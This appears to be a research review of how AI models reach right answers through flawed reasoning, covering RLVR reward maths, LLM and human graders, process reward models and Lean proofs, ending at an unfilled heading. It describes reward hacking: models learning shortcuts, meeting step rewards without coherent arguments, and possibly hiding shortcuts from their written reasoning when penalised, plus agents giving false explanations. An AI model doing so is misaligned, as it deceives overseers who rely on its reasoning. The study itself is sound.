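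A model's size is a poor guide to how often it reaches a right answer through flawed reasoning. On AIME problems, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a lower rate of these false positives than a Llama model with 70 billion. The Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Specialized training in mathematics may explain the difference.

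Guo and colleagues tested models from early 2025, and the study of repeated attempts used even older models that did not write long chains of thought, so their rates shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. No study here gave the same solutions to all three sets of reviewers, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from the definition rather than the problems or models.

### A correct result with a false explanation

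In science, a model can also get a correct result and explain it incorrectly. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) describes a test that he presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. AI agents (models that could write and run programs) had to use a simulated light detector in ice to find out whether the arrival times of light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons.

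A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle. The light from one short stretch of its path reaches the detector almost all at once. An electron starts a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. A good way to tell them apart is therefore to measure the share of photons that arrive within one nanosecond of the first. At a distance of 10 meters, this share was 37 percent for muons and 17 percent for electrons.

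Eulig gave Claude Opus 4.6 the problem five times without suggesting any measure. In three runs, the agent calculated the share of photons in the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's time span. At 10 meters, this share was 92 percent for electrons and 69 percent for muons, which separates them. The agent attributed this to electrons producing a sharper burst of early light, but the one-nanosecond measure shows the opposite.

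The real cause was the number of photons. At 10 meters an electron event typically had 114 and a muon event only 14. The more photons an event has, the more likely it is that a few arrive very late and stretch the time span. If a late photon stretches an event from 20 to 100 nanoseconds, its first quarter grows from 5 to 25 nanoseconds and takes in far more of the light. At 25 meters both particles produced only about four photons per event, and the shares were equal at 51 percent. The separation disappeared once the photon counts were similar, which the agents' explanation would not have predicted.

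In another five runs, Eulig gave the agents a misleading hint that electrons should have the larger share of early light. All five rejected it after looking at the data. But one of them then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and falsely claimed that the geometry of a muon's path produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own results gave 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 meters.

Eulig found a correct result with a false explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. The conference's abstract for *Position* gives the Gemini count as 4 of 8. The difference may come from a fourth Gemini run with an unsupported explanation, which the full paper describes but excludes because the result failed when Eulig recalculated it.

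The study shows that this failure occurs, but it is too small to show how often. It used one simulation, and Eulig alone classified the runs. Attempts to prevent the failure had mixed results. With a five-step procedure that required the agents to challenge their own conclusions, the failure occurred in none of five Claude runs but in both Gemini runs that used it. When Eulig supplied the one-nanosecond measure and explained the physics, Claude used it correctly in all five runs.

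Checking the result at 10 meters would not have exposed the false explanations. Eulig proposes turning an explanation into a prediction and testing that prediction at a distance the agent didn't use to justify the explanation. This exposed four of the seven cases, and recalculating the one-nanosecond measure exposed the other three. He designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven is not a fair estimate of how well the checks would work on new runs. Neither check needed new simulations here, because the data contradicting each explanation already existed.

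## What training on final answers rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an unsound solution with a correct final answer earns the same reward as a sound solution. Whether this makes the model's reasoning worse depends on which kind of solution earns the reward more often.

### One round of training

DeepSeek and many others use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each round has four steps:

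1. The model writes several solutions to the same question.
2. A program scores each solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's "advantage".
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

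Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The program checks only the final answer, so a false positive also gets 1.73. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### When the reward favors sound reasoning

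Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this training improves reasoning although nobody checks it. Let p be the share of a model's solutions to a question that are sound, and let a and b again be the chances that a sound and an unsound solution reach the right answer. The average score is then

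m = pa + (1 − p)b

A sound solution scores a on average and an unsound one scores b. Subtracting m from each gives

a − m = (1 − p)(a − b)

b − m = −p(a − b)

Dividing by the standard deviation, √(m(1 − m)), gives the expected advantages. If a is greater than b, the expected advantage is positive for sound solutions and negative for unsound ones, so training should make sound reasoning more common.

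This holds even when most right answers are false positives. With p = 0.05, a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, one right answer in three comes from sound reasoning, but the expected advantage is 2.31 for a sound solution and −0.12 for an unsound one. Each false positive has a large positive advantage, but nine unsound solutions fail for every one that reaches the right answer, and their combined negative advantages outweigh it. Final answers can therefore be useful for training a model even when they are a poor way to judge a single solution.

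Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts reaches the right answer. When N is large, a base model (the model before this training) often solves as many problems as the trained one, or more. Some researchers concluded that the training only makes the model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's right answers came from faulty reasoning, so they counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and correct reasoning.

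Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained on final answers. When a solution counted only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed less on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model was no better on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. The researchers used a small language model to check the reasoning in each solution several times, and they confirmed some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

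They also repeated the training. The share of right answers that had correct reasoning began to rise almost immediately. But after 180 steps, when the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, a substantial fraction of those solutions still had flawed reasoning. This is hard to fix because once sound and unsound solutions to a question all reach the right answer, a − b in the formula is zero and both kinds get the same reward.

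### When the reward favors shortcuts

If b is greater than a, the signs reverse and training makes sound reasoning rarer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can occur when a model's bias happens to give the right answer. This is realistic, since Ren and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max were right slightly more often when they took shortcuts than when they didn't. However, those figures pool many problems, while GRPO compares solutions to the same problem.

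Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach the same condition in *Rate or Fate?*, which studies answer checkers that make mistakes. In their model, the outcome depends on the difference between the rates at which the checker accepts good and bad solutions. If "good" means soundly reasoned, this difference is a − b. When it is positive, bad solutions eventually die out. When it is zero, training favors neither kind, and when it is negative, bad solutions take over. They tested this by training a small model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting its rewards. The model's accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

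Their model also predicts that checking errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as the difference stays positive. This is less reassuring for false positives, because b averages over very different kinds of unsound solution. Suppose 5 percent of solutions are sound and right 95 percent of the time, 9.5 percent use a shortcut that always works on this question, and the other 85.5 percent always fail. Then b is still 0.1, and the average unsound solution has an advantage of −0.12. But the shortcut has an advantage of 2.45, slightly more than the 2.31 for sound solutions. Training first removes the unsound solutions that always fail. Every unsound solution left then uses the shortcut, so b is 1 and the share of sound solutions starts to fall.

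Training can favor a shortcut even when it works no more often than sound reasoning. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of solution always succeed, the one most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. And if a model never writes a sound solution to a question, training has no sound reasoning to reinforce. Guo and colleagues found no sound solutions among the 13 that reached right answers to their IMO problems, so training on those solutions would have rewarded only unsound reasoning.

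Results in *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggest that b can rise as training proceeds, though Wen and colleagues expect it to fall. *FAPO* reports flawed reasoning in 20 to 40 percent of right answers from three models. When one 7-billion-parameter model was trained on final answers, its accuracy climbed steadily while the flawed share of its right answers stayed at about 30 percent.

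Suppose accuracy rises from 40 to 80 percent, the flawed share stays at 30 percent and sound solutions are always right. Sound solutions then grow from 28 to 56 percent of all solutions, so the training does improve reasoning. But false positives also double, from 12 to 24 percent, and b rises from 17 to 55 percent, so the reward becomes progressively worse at separating sound reasoning from unsound.

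False positives don't always become more common during training, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming, where a false positive is a wrong program that passes the tests. It cites an audit of two public training sets in which 25 to 28.5 percent of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong program. It also compares training on faulty tests with training on repaired ones. With the faulty tests, the amount of reward given to wrong programs stayed flat, and both models improved.

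### Two early comparisons

Before GRPO existed, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI compared feedback on answers with feedback on steps. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, used grade-school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. Their answer-only method began with five worked examples. The model wrote 96 solutions to each question and learned to imitate those with right answers, over several rounds. The Bayes formula, with p in place of s, gives the share of imitated solutions that are sound. The main alternative trained the model to imitate about 7,000 human-written solutions.

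At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions and selected one by majority vote on the answer or with a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions. Some reward models learned from final answers alone. The others, called process reward models, learned from people's judgments of each step.

| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
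| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then rewards from an answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
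| Human solutions, then rewards from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as training to imitate people's solutions, and it needed far fewer human labels. But the solutions that reached right answers contained wrong steps much more often. With the best method, 3.4 percent of right-answer solutions contained such errors, compared with 14.0 percent in the best earlier work, which used a different model. These rates are imprecise because people checked only 200 solutions for each method and often disagreed. The 3.4 percent falls to zero if an error counts only when both raters saw it, and rises to 6.8 percent if one rater is enough.

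The best method used a reward model trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the predictions of such models agreed better with people's judgments of the steps than with the answer labels used to train them. One likely reason is that a reward model can't predict later mistakes from the first few steps, so its prediction about the answer depends on whether those steps are correct. This should work well when wrong steps nearly always lead to wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to their dataset.

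In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested models based on GPT-4 on MATH, a set of harder competition-style problems. They collected 800,000 human judgments of individual steps and used them to train a process reward model. The model chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2 percent of its choices had the right answer. It did better than both majority voting and a reward model trained on final answers.

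Lightman and colleagues compared reward models but didn't use the rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions. They also scored the chosen solutions by final answer, so the 78.2 percent can include solutions that reached the right answer through unsound reasoning.

The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with small ones. They used their best process reward model in place of human judges and trained small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label:

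- a judgment of each step, up to the first mistake
- a single judgment of whether the whole solution was correct
- a check of the final answer

Judging each step worked best, followed by judging the whole solution and then checking the answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two to false positives, but add that MATH "arguably over-emphasized" this weakness of answer checking. They consider judging the whole solution a better baseline for subjects where false positives are rarer. Step labels still did better than that baseline, so they also help in another way, by showing the reward model where a solution went wrong.

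### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once with rewards for final answers and once with rewards for reasoning, and kept the other settings the same. They first had people examine solutions by the answer-trained model, which gave these counts for their six types of false positive:

| Type | Example | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
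| Numerical coincidence | Finding 9/20 instead of 7/22 when the question asks for the numerator plus the denominator | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing three cases and declaring a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct result after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming without proof that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Making a sign error that an absolute value removes | 15 |

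The most common type is also one of the mildest, since one more line can often supply the missing check. A miracle step leaves out the reasoning altogether.

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without working and checked whether the right answer was among its 64 most likely ones. It was for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of those with other false positives. They think the model had probably memorized some answers from its earlier training data, because the problems were too hard for it to solve without working and many had answers that are difficult to guess. But they note that the evidence is only correlational. A model that can narrow an answer down to a few dozen candidates may not have memorized it.

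For the reasoning reward, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point marking scheme for each training problem. The schemes had to accept any valid method while penalizing the faults in the table. Gemini then used the schemes to grade sample solutions, and a small model learned to reproduce those grades. This "rubric reward model" detected false positives better than an existing process reward model, but 17.6 percent of the solutions it gave 10 out of 10 were still false positives.

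Mang and colleagues then gave both trained models 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. The answer-trained model produced at least one solution that Gemini judged right and sound on 26.7 percent of the problems, and the rubric-trained model did so on 62.6 percent. When only the answer had to be right, the shares were 57.9 and 83.9 percent. The answer-trained model's 57.9 percent is poor, since 1,024 blind guesses at a problem would include the right answer 64 percent of the time.

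With so many attempts, the judge also has more chances to make a mistake. In a sample that people checked, Gemini accepted 9 of 304 false positives. At that rate, if its mistakes were independent, it would have a 78 percent chance of accepting at least one of 50 false positives for the same problem. This probably doesn't explain the improvement, because 8 of the 9 mistakes favored the answer-trained model.

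The kinds of error changed too. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected conditions from 232 to 113, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. For example, one problem describes a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The answer-trained model's solution mixed up single steps and whole rounds, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer was right by luck, because every two rounds return the point to its starting place. The rubric-trained model used this pattern correctly but wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) while checking its answer. Both solutions count as false positives, though the second is much better.

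The 71 percent drop in miracle steps probably overstates the improvement, because the counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the marking scheme. Mang and colleagues excluded them because the rubric reward can't correct faults it doesn't penalize. But as a model learns to earn full marks, fewer of its false positives are counted. In a sample checked by people, 38 percent of the answer-trained model's right answers had flawed reasoning (152 of 403), compared with 33 percent for the rubric-trained model (153 of 457). The rubric-trained model had more sound solutions, 304 against 251, but about as many false positives.

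Ding and colleagues first scored false positives the same as wrong answers, which led to better final results on AIME problems but slower early progress. A weak model may produce few right answers with sound reasoning, and rewarding false positives seems to help it improve. In their final method, a sound right answer scores 1, a false positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. The average score is then the share of sound right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Training encourages false positives while this average is below 0, when wrong answers outnumber sound right ones, and discourages them once it rises above 0. This method reduced the share of flawed solutions and improved results on AIME problems and a science benchmark.

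Rewarding steps can also make the reasoning worse. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) compared rewards for steps, final answers and mixtures of the two by training a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on grade-school word problems.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning (45 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
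| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

According to the abstract, the steps-only model produced more valid steps than the answer-only model, but the paper's own results show less valid reasoning and a smaller share of correct steps. With only 45 questions, 22 percent is 10 solutions and 40 percent is 18, so chance may explain part of the difference. The reward may also have contributed. It checked whether each intermediate number matched one in a reference solution, which amounts to grading every step by its outcome. A model can earn this reward by writing the expected numbers without a coherent argument connecting them.

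### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

Training on final answers can also weaken the link between the reasoning and the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this link in two ways. First, they cut the chain of thought short at different points and made the model answer immediately. If the answer was already as likely as it would be after the full chain, the rest of the reasoning had little influence on it. Second, they deleted the answer from the chain and asked another model to work it out from the reasoning, with and without seeing the question. If both attempts agreed, the reasoning was clear enough to understand on its own.

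Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on final answers for 40 tasks, including geometry, logic puzzles and operations on grids of numbers. The reasoning came to have less influence on the model's answers in 19 tasks and became less clear in 17. It reliably improved on both measures only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning reached almost the same accuracy. The first model had learned to solve those tasks some other way, so a grader could tell little from its written steps about how it found the answer.

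*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found a more visible version of the problem in models that answer questions about images. Training on final answers raised accuracy from 51 to 54 percent, but between steps 60 and 140, the share of solutions whose reasoning didn't match their answer rose from 6 to 19 percent. Adding a process reward model's score to the reward did little to prevent this.

Yu and colleagues had more success with two other remedies. On eight tasks where the reasoning had almost no influence, they first trained the model on explanations written by a stronger model, with the final answers left out. With 64 or more explanations per task, the reasoning became much clearer and more influential during the later training on answers, and final accuracy was higher. The second remedy was to add either of their two measures to the reward, which generally improved both measures and left accuracy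 about the same as rewarding answers alone.

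## Checking the reasoning, and how the checkers fail

A grader can't tell from the final answer alone that it is a false positive, so checking the reasoning requires someone or something to read the solution. Expert referees, language models, process reward models and proof checkers can all do this. A check can cost as little as a few cents or take more than a day of a specialist's time. All of these checkers miss some errors, and those built on language models do worse when the final answer is right, which is when a grader most needs them.

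### Expert referees

On June 4 and 5, 2026, mathematicians met at Harvard to grade proofs by AI systems, much as they would for a journal. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The ten problems came from mathematicians who had solved them but not published the solutions. Four AI systems each had 24 hours and one attempt at the set. One system returned nothing for one problem, which left 39 solutions. The organizers hid the systems' identities behind animal names and gave each solution to two or three of the 30 specialist referees.

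Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Editors then gave each solution a single verdict, and it passed if it needed at most minor revisions. When some referees asked where minor revisions ended, the editors told them to call an error minor if a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. They also ruled that a correct, comprehensible proof could get no worse than minor revisions for bad writing or missing citations.

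| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen solutions passed, but only five were essentially flawless. The three best systems scored 6, 5 and 5 by the official standard and would have scored 2, 1 and 2 if only flawless proofs counted. The scores therefore depend much more on the standard than on which of these systems is graded.

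The 12 verdicts of minor revisions cover very different faults. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, and two of them even reused his labels B, T, D and H without citing the paper. A journal would probably have rejected such a submission at once, but it passed here because the mathematics was correct. Another problem asked for which probabilities p an inequality always holds. ProofCouncil settled some values of p and left others open, and all three referees asked only for minor revisions. The mathematicians who set the problem hadn't settled every value either. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* calls the threshold "somewhat murky" and gives the best system six or seven correct solutions.

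The referees caught errors that other readers would probably have missed. In a problem about random differential equations, ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in that difference. In another problem, set by Larry Guth, it cited a theorem from one of Guth's own papers that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. The AI solutions tended to work through routine parts meticulously and pass quickly over the hardest step, so detail was a poor sign of soundness.

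Two days of work by 30 people comes to about a day and a half of work per solution. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that this kind of grading is "a painful, thankless task". The results don't show how many errors the referees overlooked. This matters for anyone who uses their reports to test automatic checkers, as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does with 24 known errors in 13 of the proofs. If a checker found a real error that the referees had missed, the test would presumably count it as a false alarm.

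For the next batch, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with bad citations no longer shared a category with a flawed one. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra seven. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a missing solution scored 0, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a wrong proof. Anthropic's system, Siege, withheld five of its ten solutions, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The pass mark of 0.5 still allows small errors, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, so ProofCouncil's nine passing proofs may not all be flawless.

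### Right answers with planted flaws

Language models can grade thousands of solutions for less than a day of an expert's time. To find out how well they do it, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took school and competition problems with correct solutions, damaged the reasoning and kept the answer. They call the resulting 1,001 solutions VAIR, for "Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning". Each has one of four flaws:

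- **Missing premise** (258 solutions): the question no longer contains a fact that the solution uses, so the solution relies on an invented one.
- **Shuffled steps** (259): the steps are all there but in random order.
- **Missing step** (228): the solution skips an essential inference.
- **Circular reasoning** (256): the solution asserts the answer in impressive language instead of deriving it.

Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions to give 3 only to flawless reasoning. A grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. The models could solve at least 94.7 percent of the original problems themselves. Sun and colleagues also paid 195 American adults to grade solutions with the same instructions.

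The last column below shows the factor by which a full mark from each grader should raise the odds that the reasoning is sound. This is the share of sound solutions that get full marks divided by the share of flawed solutions that do. The column has ranges because the models give full marks to between 90.5 and 96.6 percent of sound solutions.

| Grader | Flaws detected | Full mark multiplies the odds by |
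| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT o1 | 25.2% | 1.2–1.3 |
| GPT 5 | 51.6% | 1.9–2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | 4.3–4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | 5.5–5.8 |
| 195 people, easier problems | 74.5% | 3.3 |

A full mark from o1 is almost no evidence that a solution's reasoning is sound, and one from Claude Fable 5 is far from conclusive. If half of a set of solutions with right answers had flaws like these, about 15 percent of the solutions that Fable passed would be flawed.

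The comparison favors people because they graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded competition problems and did worse on them. People also marked down 17 percent of the sound solutions, compared with less than 10 percent for every model. But the gap between solving problems and spotting flaws was smaller for people. They solved 81 percent of the problems they tried and were only slightly worse at spotting flaws, whereas GPT 5 could solve nearly every problem but missed almost half of the flaws.

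### Whether a missing step is a flaw

Some of these solutions may be badly written rather than badly reasoned. One solves a problem in which Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days. It adds 22 and 11 hours, subtracts the total from 52 to get 19, and only then explains where the 22 and the 11 came from. GPT-5.4 flagged the scrambled order but, as many teachers would, gave full marks because every number was right.

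In another, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops twice, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The problem is to find how far he rode between the stops. The solution goes from the 40 miles remaining after the first stop to an answer of 25 miles without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek R1 excused this by assuming that the pupil had done the subtraction mentally. That is plausible, but a pupil who had copied the 25 from a neighbor could have written the same thing.

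Shuffled and missing steps account for 487 of the 1,001 solutions. A judge who accepted all of these and rejected all the others would score 51 percent, about the same as GPT 5. The results for each flaw fit this explanation. The models generally caught circular reasoning, many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing ones. People also did poorly on missing steps, scoring little better than chance.

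Even the circular solutions are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the pupil must find the number of trucks. The pupil cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and claims that there must be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks, and Sun and colleagues object that the model credited the pupil with an equation the pupil never wrote. But amid the nonsense, the pupil also wrote that 20 and its double make 60 and that no other number works, which checks the answer and is enough to prove it.

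The objection is only a partial defense of the judges. The instructions warned against "logical leaps", and one of the six worked examples was a shuffled solution that scored 1 out of 3, so the models did not follow the standard they were given. The objection also can't account for o1's results, because even if o1 accepted all 487 shuffled or incomplete solutions, it must also have accepted at least half of those with circular reasoning or invented facts. A fair reading is that the study measures how strictly models apply a standard of complete written reasoning, and that they accept false reasoning less often than the headline figures suggest.

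### How a right answer influences the judge

Sun and colleagues argue that the right answer itself makes models lenient. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, every model they tested as a judge caught at least 97 percent of the flawed solutions. The judges might have recognized the style of the AI model that wrote those solutions, but five judges still caught between 89 and 99.6 percent when it imitated the style of the original solutions.

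That comparison involves different errors as well as different answers. Imran and Bulathwela made a closer comparison using AI-written competition solutions in which people had already marked the mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash detected errors in 93.5 percent of the solutions with wrong answers and 83 percent of a matched set with right answers. This gap is much smaller than the one in VAIR.

In a more direct test, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four openly available models had accepted and raised the final answer by one without changing the steps. Between 50 and 87 percent of the verdicts changed from correct to incorrect. This alone proves little, since a good judge should reject the new, wrong answers. But they also left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal representation of the answer with that of the wrong one. The verdicts changed about as often, and so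 did the written evaluations. Judges that had praised or excused the flawed steps now criticized them much more often. The size of this change is uncertain, because the AI model that classified the evaluations agreed with people about three times in four.

The experiment also gives a reason to distrust written reasoning in general. The judges wrote as if they had based their verdicts on the quality of the steps, but changing only the answer reversed many of those verdicts. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that solvers' written steps sometimes had little influence on their answers.

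If a model's written steps didn't produce its answer, they are poor evidence about the method that did. This is a problem when a grader reads the steps to predict how the model will do on other questions. The problem doesn't arise when the steps amount to a proof, because a proof is valid however its author found it.

Training could make written reasoning even less informative. If developers penalize a model for shortcuts that appear in its written reasoning, it can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. The second may be easier to learn, because it doesn't require the model to solve the problem properly. Any reward for good-looking steps carries the same risk, although the experiments with process rewards suggest that such rewards can also improve the reasoning itself.

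### Pupils' misconceptions and false alarms

When most right answers come from sound reasoning, even an accurate checker raises many false alarms. In Imran and Bulathwela's school mathematics data, 61 pupils in a test set had the right answer but flawed reasoning. A small model trained for the task found 57 percent of them, and Gemini 3 Flash found 84 percent. Gemini also wrongly flagged 6 percent of the pupils whose reasoning was sound.

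Out of 1,000 pupils, about 600 answer correctly with sound reasoning and 16 with flawed reasoning. At these rates, Gemini would find 13 of the 16 and wrongly suspect up to 36 others, or nearly three false alarms for each pupil it correctly flags. Imran and Bulathwela put the figure at 4.3. For my lower figure, I assumed that an answer key had already removed the pupils with wrong answers.

In a follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gave two models a marking scheme and let them mark an explanation as too brief to judge. The explanations averaged only 16 words. BERT, a small older model trained on responses to the same questions, did not have that option. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

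| Checker | Flawed reasoning found (of 61) | Sound reasoning wrongly flagged (of 2,221) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 35 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 | 198 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51 | 400 |

Gemma found 16 more cases than BERT but also raised 384 more false alarms. BERT's flags look far more reliable, but this advantage may not hold on new questions, because two of the 15 questions account for most of the flawed reasoning and BERT may have learned to flag answers to those two more readily.

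Imran and Bulathwela conclude that a program should not report pupils to a teacher on its own judgment, and propose that it first ask the pupil another question. A pupil who wrote −3 for (−8) − (−5) could try (−5) − (−8), where the false rule gives the wrong answer. A false alarm would then do little harm, since explaining one's reasoning is good practice anyway. So far they have generated such questions for seven cases, and no pupils have answered them.

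### Scoring each step

Sun and colleagues tested four scoring models on VAIR, including three process reward models, which score a solution's steps one at a time. Two of the process reward models give each step a probability of being valid, and a solution failed if any step scored below 0.5. The four models caught between 41.6 and 67.8 percent of the flaws, fewer than the best general-purpose models, although scoring each step should make process reward models harder to mislead. The most successful of the four caught 91 percent of the circular solutions but only 49 percent of those with a missing step.

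Part of the explanation may be that each step can look fine on its own. Another possible cause is how the training data is labeled. Human labeling is expensive, so developers often have a language model continue a solution many times from a given step, and label the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. Suppose Henry's solution skips the subtraction and states that he rode 25 miles between the stops. Nearly every continuation will end with 25, so the unsupported step gets an excellent label. A process reward model trained on such labels is still learning from outcome grading, applied to steps instead of whole solutions.

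Checking steps in order can also blame the wrong step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a bad step may look reasonable until a later one depends on it. For example, rounding √2 to 1.4 does no harm until a later step multiplies by 1,000 and gives the nearest whole number as 1,400 instead of 1,414. A checker that compares each step only with earlier ones may accept the rounding and reject the multiplication, which was done correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore also check whether each step can support the next one, and then search backwards for the origin of the error. Correcting the multiplication would teach the wrong lesson to a pupil or model that learns from the feedback.

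### What a formal proof settles

A formal proof removes almost all doubt about the steps. A small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed logical rules, and Lean can also list every axiom the proof uses. A confident tone or a familiar answer doesn't affect the check. Lean also avoids the dispute about shuffled and missing steps, because it rejects any proof that uses a result before establishing it or leaves a gap that an automatic routine can't fill.

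The price of formal proofs has fallen a long way. *Eureka* (2026) reports that AI wrote Lean proofs for 80 percent of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, on a budget of 18 cents per problem. Olympiad problems took $1.02, mostly because of failed attempts. Research problems cost more. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026), an AI system settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem.

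Lean can even grade attempts at problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI models $300 per problem. A model scored by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean, so the test needed neither an answer key nor referees. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and the others zero. A low score is weak evidence of how well a model reasons informally, because a good argument that nobody has translated into Lean gets no credit.

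Lean can't determine whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers. A careless author could therefore prove that a − b is never negative. The proof would be valid, but a reader who took a and b to be ordinary integers would believe something false.

Someone therefore has to read the statement and every definition behind it. *ProofVMM* (2026) sets out a procedure for this and applies it to a project that seeks faster ways to multiply large numbers. A theorem about a computer's speed depends on what the computer can do in one step, and a generous enough definition would make almost any speed provable. The auditors compared the project's formal definition with its plain-English description and confirmed that both match the standard definition.

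Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem is easiest for famous problems. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts that people had publicly agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone proved it. Hundreds of obscure problems at once require much more checking. Four days after OpenAI released its 372 results, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

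Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or interesting. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the list of problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Checking those proofs in Lean would not have exposed the mistake.

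### Correct methods that graders reject

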